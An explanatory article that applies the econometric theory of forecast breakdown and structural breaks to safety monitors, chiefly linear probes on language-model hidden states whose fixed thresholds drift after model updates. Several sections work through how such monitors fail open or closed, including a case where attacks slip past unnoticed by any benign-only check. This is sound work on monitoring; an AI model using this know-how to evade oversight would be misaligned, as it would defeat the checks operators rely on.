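# Forecast breakdown under structural breaks and the failure of AI monitors

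## What do forecast breakdown and monitor failure mean?

In econometrics, a forecast breakdown occurs when a model predicts clearly worse in use than it did on the data used to fit it. This usually happens because the economy has changed since the model was fitted. AI companies face a similar risk with monitors, the learned classifiers that scan a language model's traffic for harmful requests. Engineers fit a monitor to one dataset, choose a fixed cut-off score, and leave it running while the users, their tasks and the language model change.

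Growth forecasts around recessions are a well-documented example. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, including 153 recession years, meaning years in which output fell. In April of the year before a recession, the average private-sector forecast was 5.85 percentage points too high. The gap was still 4.82 points that October, then fell to 2.01 by April of the recession year and 0.41 by the following October. For the United States in 2009, forecasters began in January 2008 at about 3% growth and lowered their forecasts month by month to the actual figure of about −3%. They could tell that something was wrong, since they revised faster than in ordinary years, but they kept revising too little.

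The monitor case comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a small classifier on the internal states of Mistral-7B v0.1, an openly available language model, and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the base version of Mistral with its instruction-tuned release, without changing the classifier or the threshold. The share of benign prompts above the threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the most common measure of classifier quality barely changed. This rise was the largest among the 18 combinations of update and dataset in their main results, and in seven of those the rate stayed within a factor of two.

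### Breaks and breakdowns

The data-generating process is whatever actually produces the observations. For GDP, that means the spending, hiring and lending of millions of people and firms, plus the statistical office's way of adding it all up. Nobody knows it in full. A forecasting model is a simplified stand-in for it, with coefficients that the forecaster estimates from past data. The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster stands when making the forecast, with only the data available by then. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast UK inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022; that November is the forecast origin. Inflation came out at 9.2%, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*

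A series is stationary if its mean and variance stay constant over time, along with the correlations between values a given distance apart. Any stretch of such a series looks statistically like any other, and it hardly matters whether the data come from 1960 or 2010. Few economic series are like that. A minimal model helps to separate the ways in which they can change:

$$y_{t+1} = \mu + \beta\,(x_t - \kappa) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

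Here $y$ is next quarter's growth, and $x$ is a predictor the forecaster can observe now, such as an interest rate. The average of $y$ is $\mu$, the average of $x$ is $\kappa$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly growth responds to the predictor.

A structural break is a lasting change in the data-generating process, so that relations estimated earlier no longer hold. If the break changes the mean of a variable, econometricians call it a location shift. If $\mu$ falls from 2.5% to 1%, forecasts that still use the old $\mu$ will be 1.5 points too high on average until somebody re-estimates it. A slope break is a change in $\beta$, as when growth starts to react twice as strongly to interest rates. Econometricians have classified the possible sources of forecast error and consider some more dangerous than others. The Economics Observatory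 article names the location shift as the basic cause of forecast failure.

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a forecast breakdown as a model performing significantly worse out-of-sample than in-sample, as judged by some loss function. In-sample data are the data the forecaster used for estimation, and out-of-sample data are those that came afterwards. A loss function assigns a penalty to each error, such as its square, and a statistical test determines whether the drop in performance is significant. Forecast breakdown is also called forecast failure.

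Breakdown is judged against the model's own record, so a crude model whose errors are as large as they always were has not broken down. Neither has a monitor that catches only 40% of harmful prompts, if it caught 40% when the engineers validated it. Both may be poor tools, but they perform as their owners have reason to expect.

### Three ways to use a score

A monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. One cheap kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states. As the language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token (a word or word fragment) at each of its layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version, a linear probe:

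$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The $x_j$ are the hidden states of the prompt's $n$ tokens at one chosen layer. Training on labelled prompts sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low. If a new prompt scores above the threshold, the operator can step in before the language model continues its answer. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the language model has already computed the hidden states.

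The threshold is a separate choice, and teams make it differently. Shire and Kim set it at the lowest score that at most 1% of a calibration set of only benign prompts reached. With 1,000 prompts in the set, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual benign prompts determine it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that look like attacks.

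Developers use a reward model's scores to compare answers, with no line between pass and fail. To build the model, they show people two answers to the same prompt, record which answer people prefer, and train the model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A score of 3.2 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the training signal that makes a language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

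An anomaly detector can be built without examples of harm. Its designer fits a description of normal data and scores each new case by its distance from that description. The simplest score is the number of standard deviations from the normal mean. If a server's load averages 40% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a reading of 60% scores 4. Detectors for images or network traffic use more complex distances. Someone usually sets a threshold on the distance, which makes the detector a monitor that scores cases by how unusual they are. It can raise an alarm about an attack that nobody has seen before, but also about something new and harmless.

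### Counting the errors of a monitor

The table below restates the Mistral case as counts. Shire and Kim tested on 2,000 benign and 2,000 harmful prompts. The counts are their average rates multiplied by those totals and rounded to the nearest prompt.

| Prompts | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, before the update | 20 | 1,980 | 1.01% |
| Benign, after the update | 302 | 1,698 | 15.12% |
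| Harmful, before the update | 792 | 1,208 | 39.6% |
| Harmful, after the update | 1,582 | 418 | 79.1% |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags. The two rates at the deployed threshold are the monitor's operating point. Here the operating point moved from (1.01%, 39.6%) to (15.12%, 79.1%) even though the threshold stayed the same. Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles and fails open when that rate falls to half or less, in which case it lets through more than its operator intended.

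Recession forecasts fit the same scheme if a forecast of negative growth counts as a flag. In April of the year before the one being forecast, private-sector forecasters flagged 5 of the 153 recessions in An and colleagues' data, a true-positive rate of 3%, and raised false alarms in 8 of 1,153 other years. By October of the forecast year, they had flagged 118 of the recessions and raised 33 false alarms.

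AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose three benign prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful prompts score 2.5 and 4, and the monitor flags any score of 3.5 or higher. Five of the six harmful-benign pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, and the monitor flags one harmful prompt and no benign ones. If every score rises by 1, AUROC stays the same, but the monitor flags both harmful prompts and one of the three benign ones. Mistral's update had a broadly similar effect. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, while the false-positive rate rose about fifteenfold.

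Whether this monitor got worse depends on the loss function, because it caught twice as many harmful prompts as before but also raised more false alarms. If the false-positive rate and the miss rate are added with equal weights, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.36, an improvement. If a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, the ratio that Kramár and colleagues use for ordinary traffic, the total rises from about 0.7 to 1.7. The heavier weight is closer to what operators face, since nearly all traffic is benign. On a million benign prompts a day, the update would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000.

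### Two vocabularies for change

Machine-learning researchers have their own names for what can change after deployment. Each input $x$ has a true label $y$, harmful or benign. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label for any given input does not, as when users begin to paste whole code repositories into their prompts. In label shift, only the class frequencies change. For example, attacks become more common, but attacks and benign prompts each look the same as before. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, as when a company tightens its usage policy and a request it used to allow becomes a violation.

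These names do not correspond one-to-one with the econometric ones. In the growth equation, if $\mu$ falls, the same interest rate now goes with lower growth, so a location shift of this kind is a concept shift. A slope break is also a concept shift, so one machine learning term covers two events that econometricians distinguish. If the interest rate instead drifts to a new level while $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ stay the same, the input has undergone covariate shift and average growth has also moved, but a well-estimated model tracks the change.

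For a monitor, the mean that matters is the mean of the score, which is itself a model's output. A location shift is then a change in the average score of benign or harmful cases, and a slope break is a change in how well the score separates them. Covariate shift can cause either of these, or neither. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to very long ones. One reason is that the linear probe averages over tokens, so a single harmful sentence has little effect on the score of a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens. This lowers the scores of harmful prompts in particular, which shifts their mean and reduces the separation between harmful and benign prompts.

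Label shift can change the share of prompts flagged without changing the monitor's operating point. At the pre-update rates in the table, if harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the share of all prompts flagged would rise from about 1.4% to 2.9%. An operator who watches only the volume of flags could mistake this for a breakdown, even though neither error rate has changed.

The Mistral case is even harder to classify, because the answer depends on what $x$ means, and a deployed system has several candidates. If $x$ is the prompt, there was no shift of any kind, since the prompts and their labels were the same before and after. If $x$ is the hidden state, there was certainly covariate shift, and the relation between hidden states and labels may have changed as well.

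### Who gets to see the outcome

The similarity between the two fields raises two questions. Can we use the classification of forecast errors to predict which changes in deployment will break a monitor? And which of the forecasters' remedies still work for fixing a monitor's threshold?

Monitors look harder to repair than forecasting models, because many forecasting remedies start from a recent error, and measuring an error requires a known outcome. Growth forecasters get an outcome within months. The first figures are rough because, as the Economics Observatory article explains, statisticians fill in for firms that have not yet reported, using rules that date from before the shift. Forecasters can still use these figures to estimate the size and sign of their error, though they may not act on it. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes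 the official forecasts for the public finances, kept predicting productivity growth at the pre-2008 rate long after that growth had stopped.

Operators of monitors seldom get such evidence at all. When a monitor misses a harmful prompt, usually nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake. Reviewers can check the flagged prompts, which shows how many alarms were false but not how many attacks got through. They could also label a random sample of traffic, but if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, they would have to read about 100,000 prompts to find a hundred harmful ones. Developers of reward models can get evidence more easily, by paying people for new comparisons. Whether an anomaly detector's misses come to light depends on what it monitors, since a failing pump eventually stops but a careful intruder may never be discovered.

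In Shire and Kim's set-up, the deployer sees unlabelled traffic after an update and gets no new labels. The deployer still has the benign prompts used to set the threshold, and can run them through the new model to re-estimate the false-positive rate, at least for prompts like the stored ones. To estimate the true-positive rate, the deployer needs harmful prompts labelled before the update.

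## Why do shifts in the mean cause most forecast failures?

Growth forecasters eventually see their errors, so econometricians have been able to study the causes. The best-developed account is by David Hendry of Oxford University and Michael Clements, then at the University of Warwick. In an interview with Ericsson (2016), in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Hendry traced it back to a failure of his own. In late 1967 he used a small model from his doctoral work to forecast British consumer spending for the next two quarters. The model missed both the rush to buy durable goods when the finance minister then threatened to raise the sales tax and the fall in spending after the tax went up.

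Hendry at first blamed poorly built models. He changed his mind after 1991, when he advised a parliamentary enquiry into several years of bad Treasury forecasts and found almost no theory of why economic forecasts fail. He and Clements then set out to list every possible source of forecast error and work out the effect of each.

### Seven sources of error

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, sort forecast errors into seven sources. They distinguish a model's deterministic terms from its stochastic terms. The forecaster knows the future values of deterministic terms, such as the intercept or a time trend, but not those of the variables in stochastic terms, such as interest rates. It matters whether each source's contribution to the error averages zero over many forecasts. If it does, the forecasts become noisier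 but stay right on average. Otherwise, they repeatedly miss in the same direction.

| Source of error | Example for a growth forecast | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift after the forecast origin | Average growth drops from 2.5% to 0.5% | Not zero |
| Slope break after the forecast origin | Growth becomes twice as sensitive to interest rates | Zero, if no mean moves |
| Misspecified deterministic terms | The model ignores an earlier drop in average growth | Not zero |
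| Misspecified stochastic terms | The model leaves out oil prices | Zero, if no mean moves |
| Measurement error at the forecast origin | The first GDP figures overstate current growth | Not zero, if the figures are biased |
| Estimation uncertainty | Sixty quarters of data give imprecise coefficients | Usually close to zero |
| Innovation errors | A strike that nobody could have foreseen | Zero |

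Besides location shifts, misspecified deterministic terms and measurement errors can bias a forecast. Misspecification is avoidable, because a wrong trend or a forgotten shift already shows up in the data used for estimation, where careful testing should find it. Measurement errors can be large. Ericsson shows that the first estimates of UK growth were too high in every quarter of 2008, and by 3 to 5 percentage points at annual rates in the last three. A forecast that starts from such an estimate can be biased, but the apparent failure goes away once statisticians revise the data. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, therefore arrives at location shifts by elimination, because they are the one source of lasting bias that good modelling and good data cannot remove beforehand.

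### A regression written around its means

The growth equation from the previous section shows why the mean is special. Here it has two predictors, and the long-run mean of growth is called $\theta$ because econometricians often use $\mu$ for the intercept:

$$y_{t+1} = \theta + \beta_1(x_{1,t}-\kappa_1) + \beta_2(x_{2,t}-\kappa_2) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Each bracket measures how far a predictor is from its mean, so each bracket averages zero. Any linear regression on stationary data can be rewritten in this form.

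Suppose the forecaster doesn't know that $x_2$ matters, and that the two predictors are uncorrelated. The forecast is $\theta + \beta_1(x_1-\kappa_1)$ and the error is

$$\beta_2(x_{2,t}-\kappa_2) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

This error averages zero. Its variance is larger than that of $\varepsilon$ alone, but the same extra noise was present in the estimation sample, so the model forecasts about as well as it fitted the past and has not broken down. If the predictors are correlated, the estimate of $\beta_1$ absorbs part of the effect of $x_2$, and the error still averages zero.

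Now give the forecaster the complete equation with exactly the right coefficients, and let the mean move from $\theta$ to $\theta^*$ just after the forecast origin. The error becomes

$$(\theta^* - \theta) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Every later forecast is off by $\theta^*-\theta$ on average, until somebody changes the model's constant.

If the slopes change to $\beta_1^*$ and $\beta_2^*$ while all the means stay put, the error is

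$$(\beta_1^*-\beta_1)(x_{1,t}-\kappa_1) + (\beta_2^*-\beta_2)(x_{2,t}-\kappa_2) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Both brackets still average zero. The forecasts are noisier than before, but they are not biased.

If the predictors' means change but $\theta$ does not, forecasts stay unbiased when the model leaves those predictors out or measures each one from its current mean. They become biased when the model still uses the old $\kappa$, so a stronger version of this result, which holds that forecasts stay unbiased as long as $\theta$ does not move, is not true in general. Suppose interest rates used to average 2% and now average 4%, but the economy has adjusted and average growth is the same as before. A model with a slope of −0.5 that still measures rates from 2% treats an ordinary rate of 4% as two points above normal, and forecasts growth one point too low every time.

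Hendry warns that a model's mean can shift even when the mean of the data does not. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) describes the harmful changes most accurately, as those that create a mismatch between the mean of the data and the mean of the model's predictions. A location shift in the outcome is the most obvious cause of such a mismatch, but a shift in a predictor can also cause one.

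### Models that return to the old mean

Most forecasting models also use the recent past of the variable they forecast. The simplest one is

$$y_t = \theta + \rho\,(y_{t-1}-\theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\rho$, here between 0 and 1, is the share of last period's deviation from the mean that carries over to this period. Econometricians call this an equilibrium-correction model, because its forecasts always head back towards $\theta$. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, point out that the class is huge. It includes ordinary regressions, systems of several such equations, and the large theoretical models that central banks use.

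One might expect such a model to recover from a location shift by itself, since each forecast starts from the latest outcome. To see why it doesn't, subtract the forecast from what actually happens after the mean has moved to $\theta^*$:

$$\left[\theta^* + \rho(y_{t-1}-\theta^*) + \varepsilon_t\right] - \left[\theta + \rho(y_{t-1}-\theta)\right] = (1-\rho)(\theta^*-\theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

New data change the forecast and the expected outcome by the same amount, so the latest outcome $y_{t-1}$ cancels and the gap between the two stays the same.

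Suppose average growth falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, with $\rho = 0.5$. Growth is exactly 2.5% in the year before the break, and the table leaves out the noise.

| Year after the break | Growth | Forecast made a year earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.63 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.56 | −1.00 |

The forecasts fall every year even though the model's coefficients have not changed, so the model is not learning. It was exactly right up to the break. From the second year on, it always forecasts that growth will partly recover from the previous year's level, but growth falls further. In a static regression, the same shift would cause an error of −2 every year.

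The British money supply is a clear example. In 1984 a change in the law led banks to pay interest on current accounts, so people kept much more money in them. Clements and Hendry used a four-variable model of M1 (cash and current accounts). Its money equation had been stable for almost a decade, but it left out the new interest rate. From 1985 to 1989 its one-quarter-ahead forecasts were for real M1 to fall, while real M1 was in its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95% forecast intervals.

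According to Hendry in the interview with Ericsson, the Treasury forecasts that led to the 1991 enquiry had gone wrong in the same way. A 1986 law made credit easier to get, and households spent more than they earned for about three years. The Treasury's models contained a long-run relation between spending and income, so they predicted that spending would soon fall back towards its usual level relative to income.

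### When a change in slope moves the mean

So far $\theta$ and the slopes have been separate quantities that can change one at a time. Modellers usually write an equation with an intercept instead:

$$y_t = \mu + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \gamma z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The long-run mean is then $\theta = (\mu + \gamma\kappa)/(1-\rho)$, where $\kappa$ is the mean of $z$. A change in $\rho$ normally changes $\theta$. Hendry and Mizon simulated this process for 50 periods with $\gamma = 1$, cut $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.4 after period 40, and restored it five periods later. They repeated the simulation with different intercepts and means for $z$.

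| Intercept | Mean of $z$ | Long-run mean before and after the cut | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Little affected |
| 10 | 0 | 50 and 16.7 | Severe failure |
| 0 | 10 | 50 and 16.7 | Severe failure |
| 10, then 50 | 10 | 100 and 100 | No failure |

The last row is the most surprising. The intercept is five times as large as before, $\rho$ has halved, and the forecasting model omits $z$, but the long-run mean is still 100 and the forecasts are fine. In the third row, the forecasts fail badly even though the forecaster has the right equation and knows the future values of $z$. Each panel shows a single random draw, but the formula for $\theta$ predicts all four results.

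The bias also persists when $\rho$ changes, but its size is no longer constant. In the second row, the average error is −20 in the first period after the break and about −7 in the fifth.

Calling a break a location shift therefore describes what happened to the mean but gives little information about the cause. Many combinations of changes in $\mu$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ produce almost the same path, and Hendry and Mizon conclude that nobody could tell them apart until long afterwards. Judging whether a slope break is harmless also requires knowing how it affects the mean. The claim that slope breaks do little damage holds only for an equation written around its means, with those means held fixed.

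The zero in the table of error sources holds only on average over all starting points, and a forecaster has only one. In the five-year example, if the mean stays at 2.5% but $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, starting from a boom year with growth of 4.5%, the model expects the boom to fade much faster than it does. Its forecasts are too low by 0.8 points in the first year and still by 0.5 points in the fifth. After a slump they would be too high by the same amounts, so the average is zero. A forecaster who sees only the boom makes five errors with the same sign, much as after a location shift, except that these errors shrink.

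### Which breaks are easy to find afterwards?

Clements and Hendry add a claim that sounds almost too convenient: the breaks that harm forecasts most are also the easiest to detect once they have happened. The reason lies in how the mean squared error breaks down:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

A location shift raises the mean squared forecast error by the square of the shift's size. In the static regression, a shift of three noise standard deviations makes the mean squared error ten times as large.

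Clements and Hendry illustrate the contrast with simulated data for two related variables. In one run, they changed every intercept and every dynamic coefficient by between 30 and 100 error standard deviations but kept the long-run means the same, and the resulting graph looks almost identical to the one with no break. In another run, they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, and the break is obvious in the graph even when it lasts for a single period.

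Slope breaks can be hard to detect, even with formal tests. Hendry simulated 1,000 samples of 120 observations from a two-variable system with means of zero. Halfway through each sample, three of the four slope coefficients changed sign. The tests detected the break less than 25% of the time, even though they used critical values for a known break date, which gave them the best possible chance.

Missing such a break can do harm even if the forecasts stay accurate, because economists also use these models to estimate how the economy responds to a policy change. In Hendry's simulation, most of those responses changed sign after the break, and a model fitted to the whole sample gave a mixture of the old and new responses.

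Part of the detectability claim is close to true by definition, because tests for forecast failure measure the size of the errors and so detect whatever adds most to it. The informative part is that large slope changes add so little. Slope breaks can still be detected in principle. In a static regression where the noise and the single predictor both have a standard deviation of 1, a location shift of 1 and a slope change of 1 each double the mean squared error, from 1 to 2. After 16 forecasts, the average error is about four standard errors from zero following the location shift, but close to zero following the slope break. Regressing the errors on the predictor after the slope break would also give a coefficient about four standard errors from zero, so the evidence is equally strong in both cases. The slope break is harder to find because the forecaster has to know which of a large model's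 dozens of predictors to check, whereas averaging the errors doesn't require this.

No test on the estimation sample can detect a shift that has not happened yet. Even the first bad forecast after a shift is weak evidence of one, because a measurement error at the forecast origin has the same initial effect. Only later outcomes and data revisions can distinguish the two.

### British output and unemployment after 2008

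In February 2007 the Bank of England expected steady growth to the end of 2009. A year later it expected a slowdown. Output then fell at an annual rate of about 9%.

To see how a standard model would have performed, Hendry and Mizon fitted an equilibrium-correction equation to UK growth from 1989 to 2007. It passed the usual checks on those data. The estimated $\rho$ of 0.537 and constant of 0.012 imply long-run growth of 2.6% a year. After a quarter with growth of −9%, the equation forecasts −3.6% for the next one, because its forecasts move back towards 2.6%. Its root mean squared error over the first five quarters of 2008 and 2009 was 0.122. A version that forecasts from the latest change in growth, and so contains no long-run mean, had an error of 0.062, although it had fitted the years before 2008 worse, with a standard error of 0.021 against 0.013.

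Unemployment was much easier to forecast over the same period. When British output fell by 2% in 1991–92, unemployment rose from 7% to 10%, but when output fell by 6% in 2008–09, unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Models that link unemployment to the gap between the real long-term interest rate and real growth, estimated on data from 1865 to 2008, forecast 2009 to 2014 without breaking down. Growth had collapsed, but the Bank of England had cut its interest rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to push down long-term rates. The falls in growth and interest rates roughly cancelled out, so the mean of the gap hardly moved. Corrections designed for location shifts brought no benefit here and made the 2010 forecast worse. Similar corrections helped in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the mean of unemployment shifted.

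The theory predicts this contrast, but the evidence is fairly weak, since it covers only a few years of forecasts around one recession. It is also partly circular, because the main sign that unemployment had no location shift is that its forecasts succeeded. One could argue that output had no shift in the mean either, only a few extraordinarily large shocks. Clements and Hendry distinguish the two cases by the sign of the errors. If a distribution occasionally produces extreme values, the next one can just as easily have the opposite sign, whereas after a location shift the next error should have the same sign as the last. A deep fall over several quarters, followed by a recovery, looks most like a temporary shift in the mean.

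### Rossi's objection

Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in how well it forecasts. Her examples are simple. Let $y_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $x$ and $\varepsilon$ both average zero, and let the forecaster believe that $y$ is unpredictable and always forecast zero. The expected squared error is

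$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_x^2$$

Suppose $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x$ has a variance of 1, and the noise variance falls from 2 to 1. The expected squared error is 2 before and after, so the break does not change performance. Now suppose $\beta$ and the noise variance both stay at 1 while the variance of $x$ rises from 1 to 3. The expected squared error doubles from 2 to 4, although $\beta$ is constant. Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecasting performance should evaluate the forecasts over time rather than test the parameters for breaks.

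The example is consistent with the algebra of Clements and Hendry. Both variables have means of zero throughout, so there is no location shift and the forecasts are unbiased in every case. But the example shows that forecasts can still fail when no mean moves. Under Giacomini and Rossi's definition, a doubling of the squared error can count as a breakdown even if the average error is zero. The taxonomy classifies that doubling under variance, as a lesser problem.

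A location shift always biases a forecast that doesn't allow for it, but it doesn't always raise the mean squared error. If the mean moves by 2 while the noise variance falls from 5 to 1, the mean squared error is 5 before the shift and 4 + 1 = 5 after it. A forecaster who tracks only squared errors sees no change, although the forecasts are now off by 2 on average.

Averages can also hide a bias if they cover too long a period. Rossi examined forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve's staff and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades after 1980. A conventional test over the whole period found no evidence against either set of forecasts, with p-values of about 0.8, because the early and late errors cancelled. A test on shorter, moving windows rejected both. Clements and Hendry would expect such long runs of errors with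 the same sign, but, as Rossi warns, a test for a non-zero average over the full sample would have missed them.

The claim that location shifts cause *most* forecast failures rests on derivations, simulations and a few well-studied episodes, not on a count of failures by cause. It also assumes a loss that grows with the size of the error, as squared error does. A finance ministry that only wants to know whether output will shrink is not misled by a forecast of 2% growth when actual growth is 1%, since both are above zero. The same one-point error would mislead it if the forecast were 0.5% growth and output fell by 0.5%.

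## What does the taxonomy say about a score with a threshold?

For a monitor, as for the finance ministry, it matters which side of the threshold a number falls on, but hardly matters how far from the threshold it is. The conclusions that Clements and Hendry drew from squared forecast errors may therefore not hold for a monitor.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor gives benign prompts an average score of 0 and harmful prompts an average score of 4. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of benign scores exceed. The threshold is 1.674 standard deviations below the harmful average, so the monitor flags 95.3% of harmful prompts. Its AUROC is 0.998.

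In general, let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those of the harmful scores, and $T$ the threshold. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 - T}{\sigma_0}\right),\quad \text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - T}{\sigma_1}\right),\quad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right)$$

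where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. Shire and Kim use the same expression for the false-positive rate to estimate, from stored benign prompts, how far an update has moved it.

A break can change the scores' location (both means move together), their spread (a standard deviation changes), or their separation (the gap between the means changes relative to the standard deviations).

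### Three breaks at a fixed threshold

| Break | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 95.3% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 98.5% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 88.0% | 0.998 |
| Benign standard deviation grows by 13% | 2.0% | 95.3% | 0.996 |
| Harmful mean falls from 4 to 2 | 1.0% | 37.2% | 0.921 |

Squared error would be the same for a rise of 0.5 and a fall of 0.5. For the monitor, the rise more than triples the false alarms, while the fall cuts them to a quarter but increases the share of harmful prompts let through from 4.7% to 12%. Users would soon complain about the extra false alarms, but a drop in alarms would, if anything, look like an improvement.

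The last row is the most worrying. The gap between the classes has halved and the monitor now misses most attacks, but the benign scores have the same mean, spread and share above the threshold as before, so no check that uses only benign prompts can reveal the problem. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the share of all prompts flagged falls from 1.94% to 1.36%. It would fall by the same amount if the monitor still worked as well as before and attacks dropped from 1% to 0.38% of traffic. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to score known harmful prompts after the change.

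### Why spread matters in the tail

Raising the benign standard deviation by 13% doubles the false-positive rate, and so does raising the benign mean by only 0.27. For small changes from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

$$\Delta\,\text{FPR} \approx \varphi(T)\,(\Delta\mu_0 + T\,\Delta\sigma_0)$$

where $\varphi(T)$ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. A small change in the standard deviation therefore counts $T$ times as much as an equal change in the mean, or 2.3 times in this example. With a threshold at the benign mean, $T$ would be 0 and a change in spread would have no effect. Operators put thresholds far out in the tail because they want few false alarms, and the further out the threshold is, the smaller the change in spread that doubles them.

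| Target false-positive rate | Threshold | Rise in mean that doubles it | Growth in spread that doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.36 | 28% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.21 | 7% |

These figures assume a normal distribution, but the pattern is more general. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, doubling a 1% rate takes a mean shift of about 0.49 standard deviations or a 22% increase in spread. Both changes are larger than under the normal distribution, but a given change in spread still has more than twice the effect of an equal change in the mean.

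For small breaks, this weakens the claim that location shifts dominate, but the claim still holds for large ones. Raising the benign mean by 1.33 gives a false-positive rate of 16%, and so does raising the standard deviation by the same amount, from 1 to 2.33. Beyond that point the mean matters more. If the mean rises by 3, the monitor flags 75% of benign prompts, compared with 28% if the standard deviation rises from 1 to 4. Growth in spread alone can never push the rate past 50%, because half of the benign scores stay below their mean and therefore below the threshold.

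Squared error behaves similarly. If the mean squared error starts at 1, a mean shift of 0.27 adds about 0.07, and a 13% rise in the standard deviation adds about 0.28. Bias aside, econometricians put location shifts first because the shifts that interest them are often several standard deviations wide. Monitors may face smaller shifts. In the registered part of Shire and Kim's study of real updates, the false-positive rate clearly moved in 22 cases. The shift in mean alone explained the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 9 of those cases, and the mean and spread together did so in 17.

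The econometricians could reply that a lasting rise in spread is itself a location shift, in the variance. Clements and Hendry point out that ARCH models, which forecast how volatile a series will be, also fail after a shift in their long-run value. This reply keeps the claim true but makes it nearly empty. One could just as well define the variable as 1 for a flagged benign prompt and 0 for an unflagged one. Its mean is the false-positive rate, so every change in that rate would be a location shift by definition.

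### From hidden states to scores

Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's features, an update that changes the average hidden state of benign prompts by a vector $d$ changes their average score by

$$w^{\top}d = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the change. Suppose a probe has two features with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A change of (3, −2) in the hidden state has a length of 3.6 but raises the score by only 0.2, because the two parts nearly cancel. A change of (0.3, 0.4) is about seven times shorter and raises the score by 0.5. The overall size of a change in the hidden states is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the scores.

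The same reasoning applies to the score's variance and the gap between the classes. The variance is $w^{\top}\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, so even a large increase in the hidden states' variation has no effect on it if the extra variation is at right angles to $w$. The gap between the classes' mean scores changes by $w^{\top}(d_1-d_0)$, where $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the average changes in the hidden states for harmful and benign prompts. If both classes move by the same vector, the gap stays the same and the score undergoes a pure location shift.

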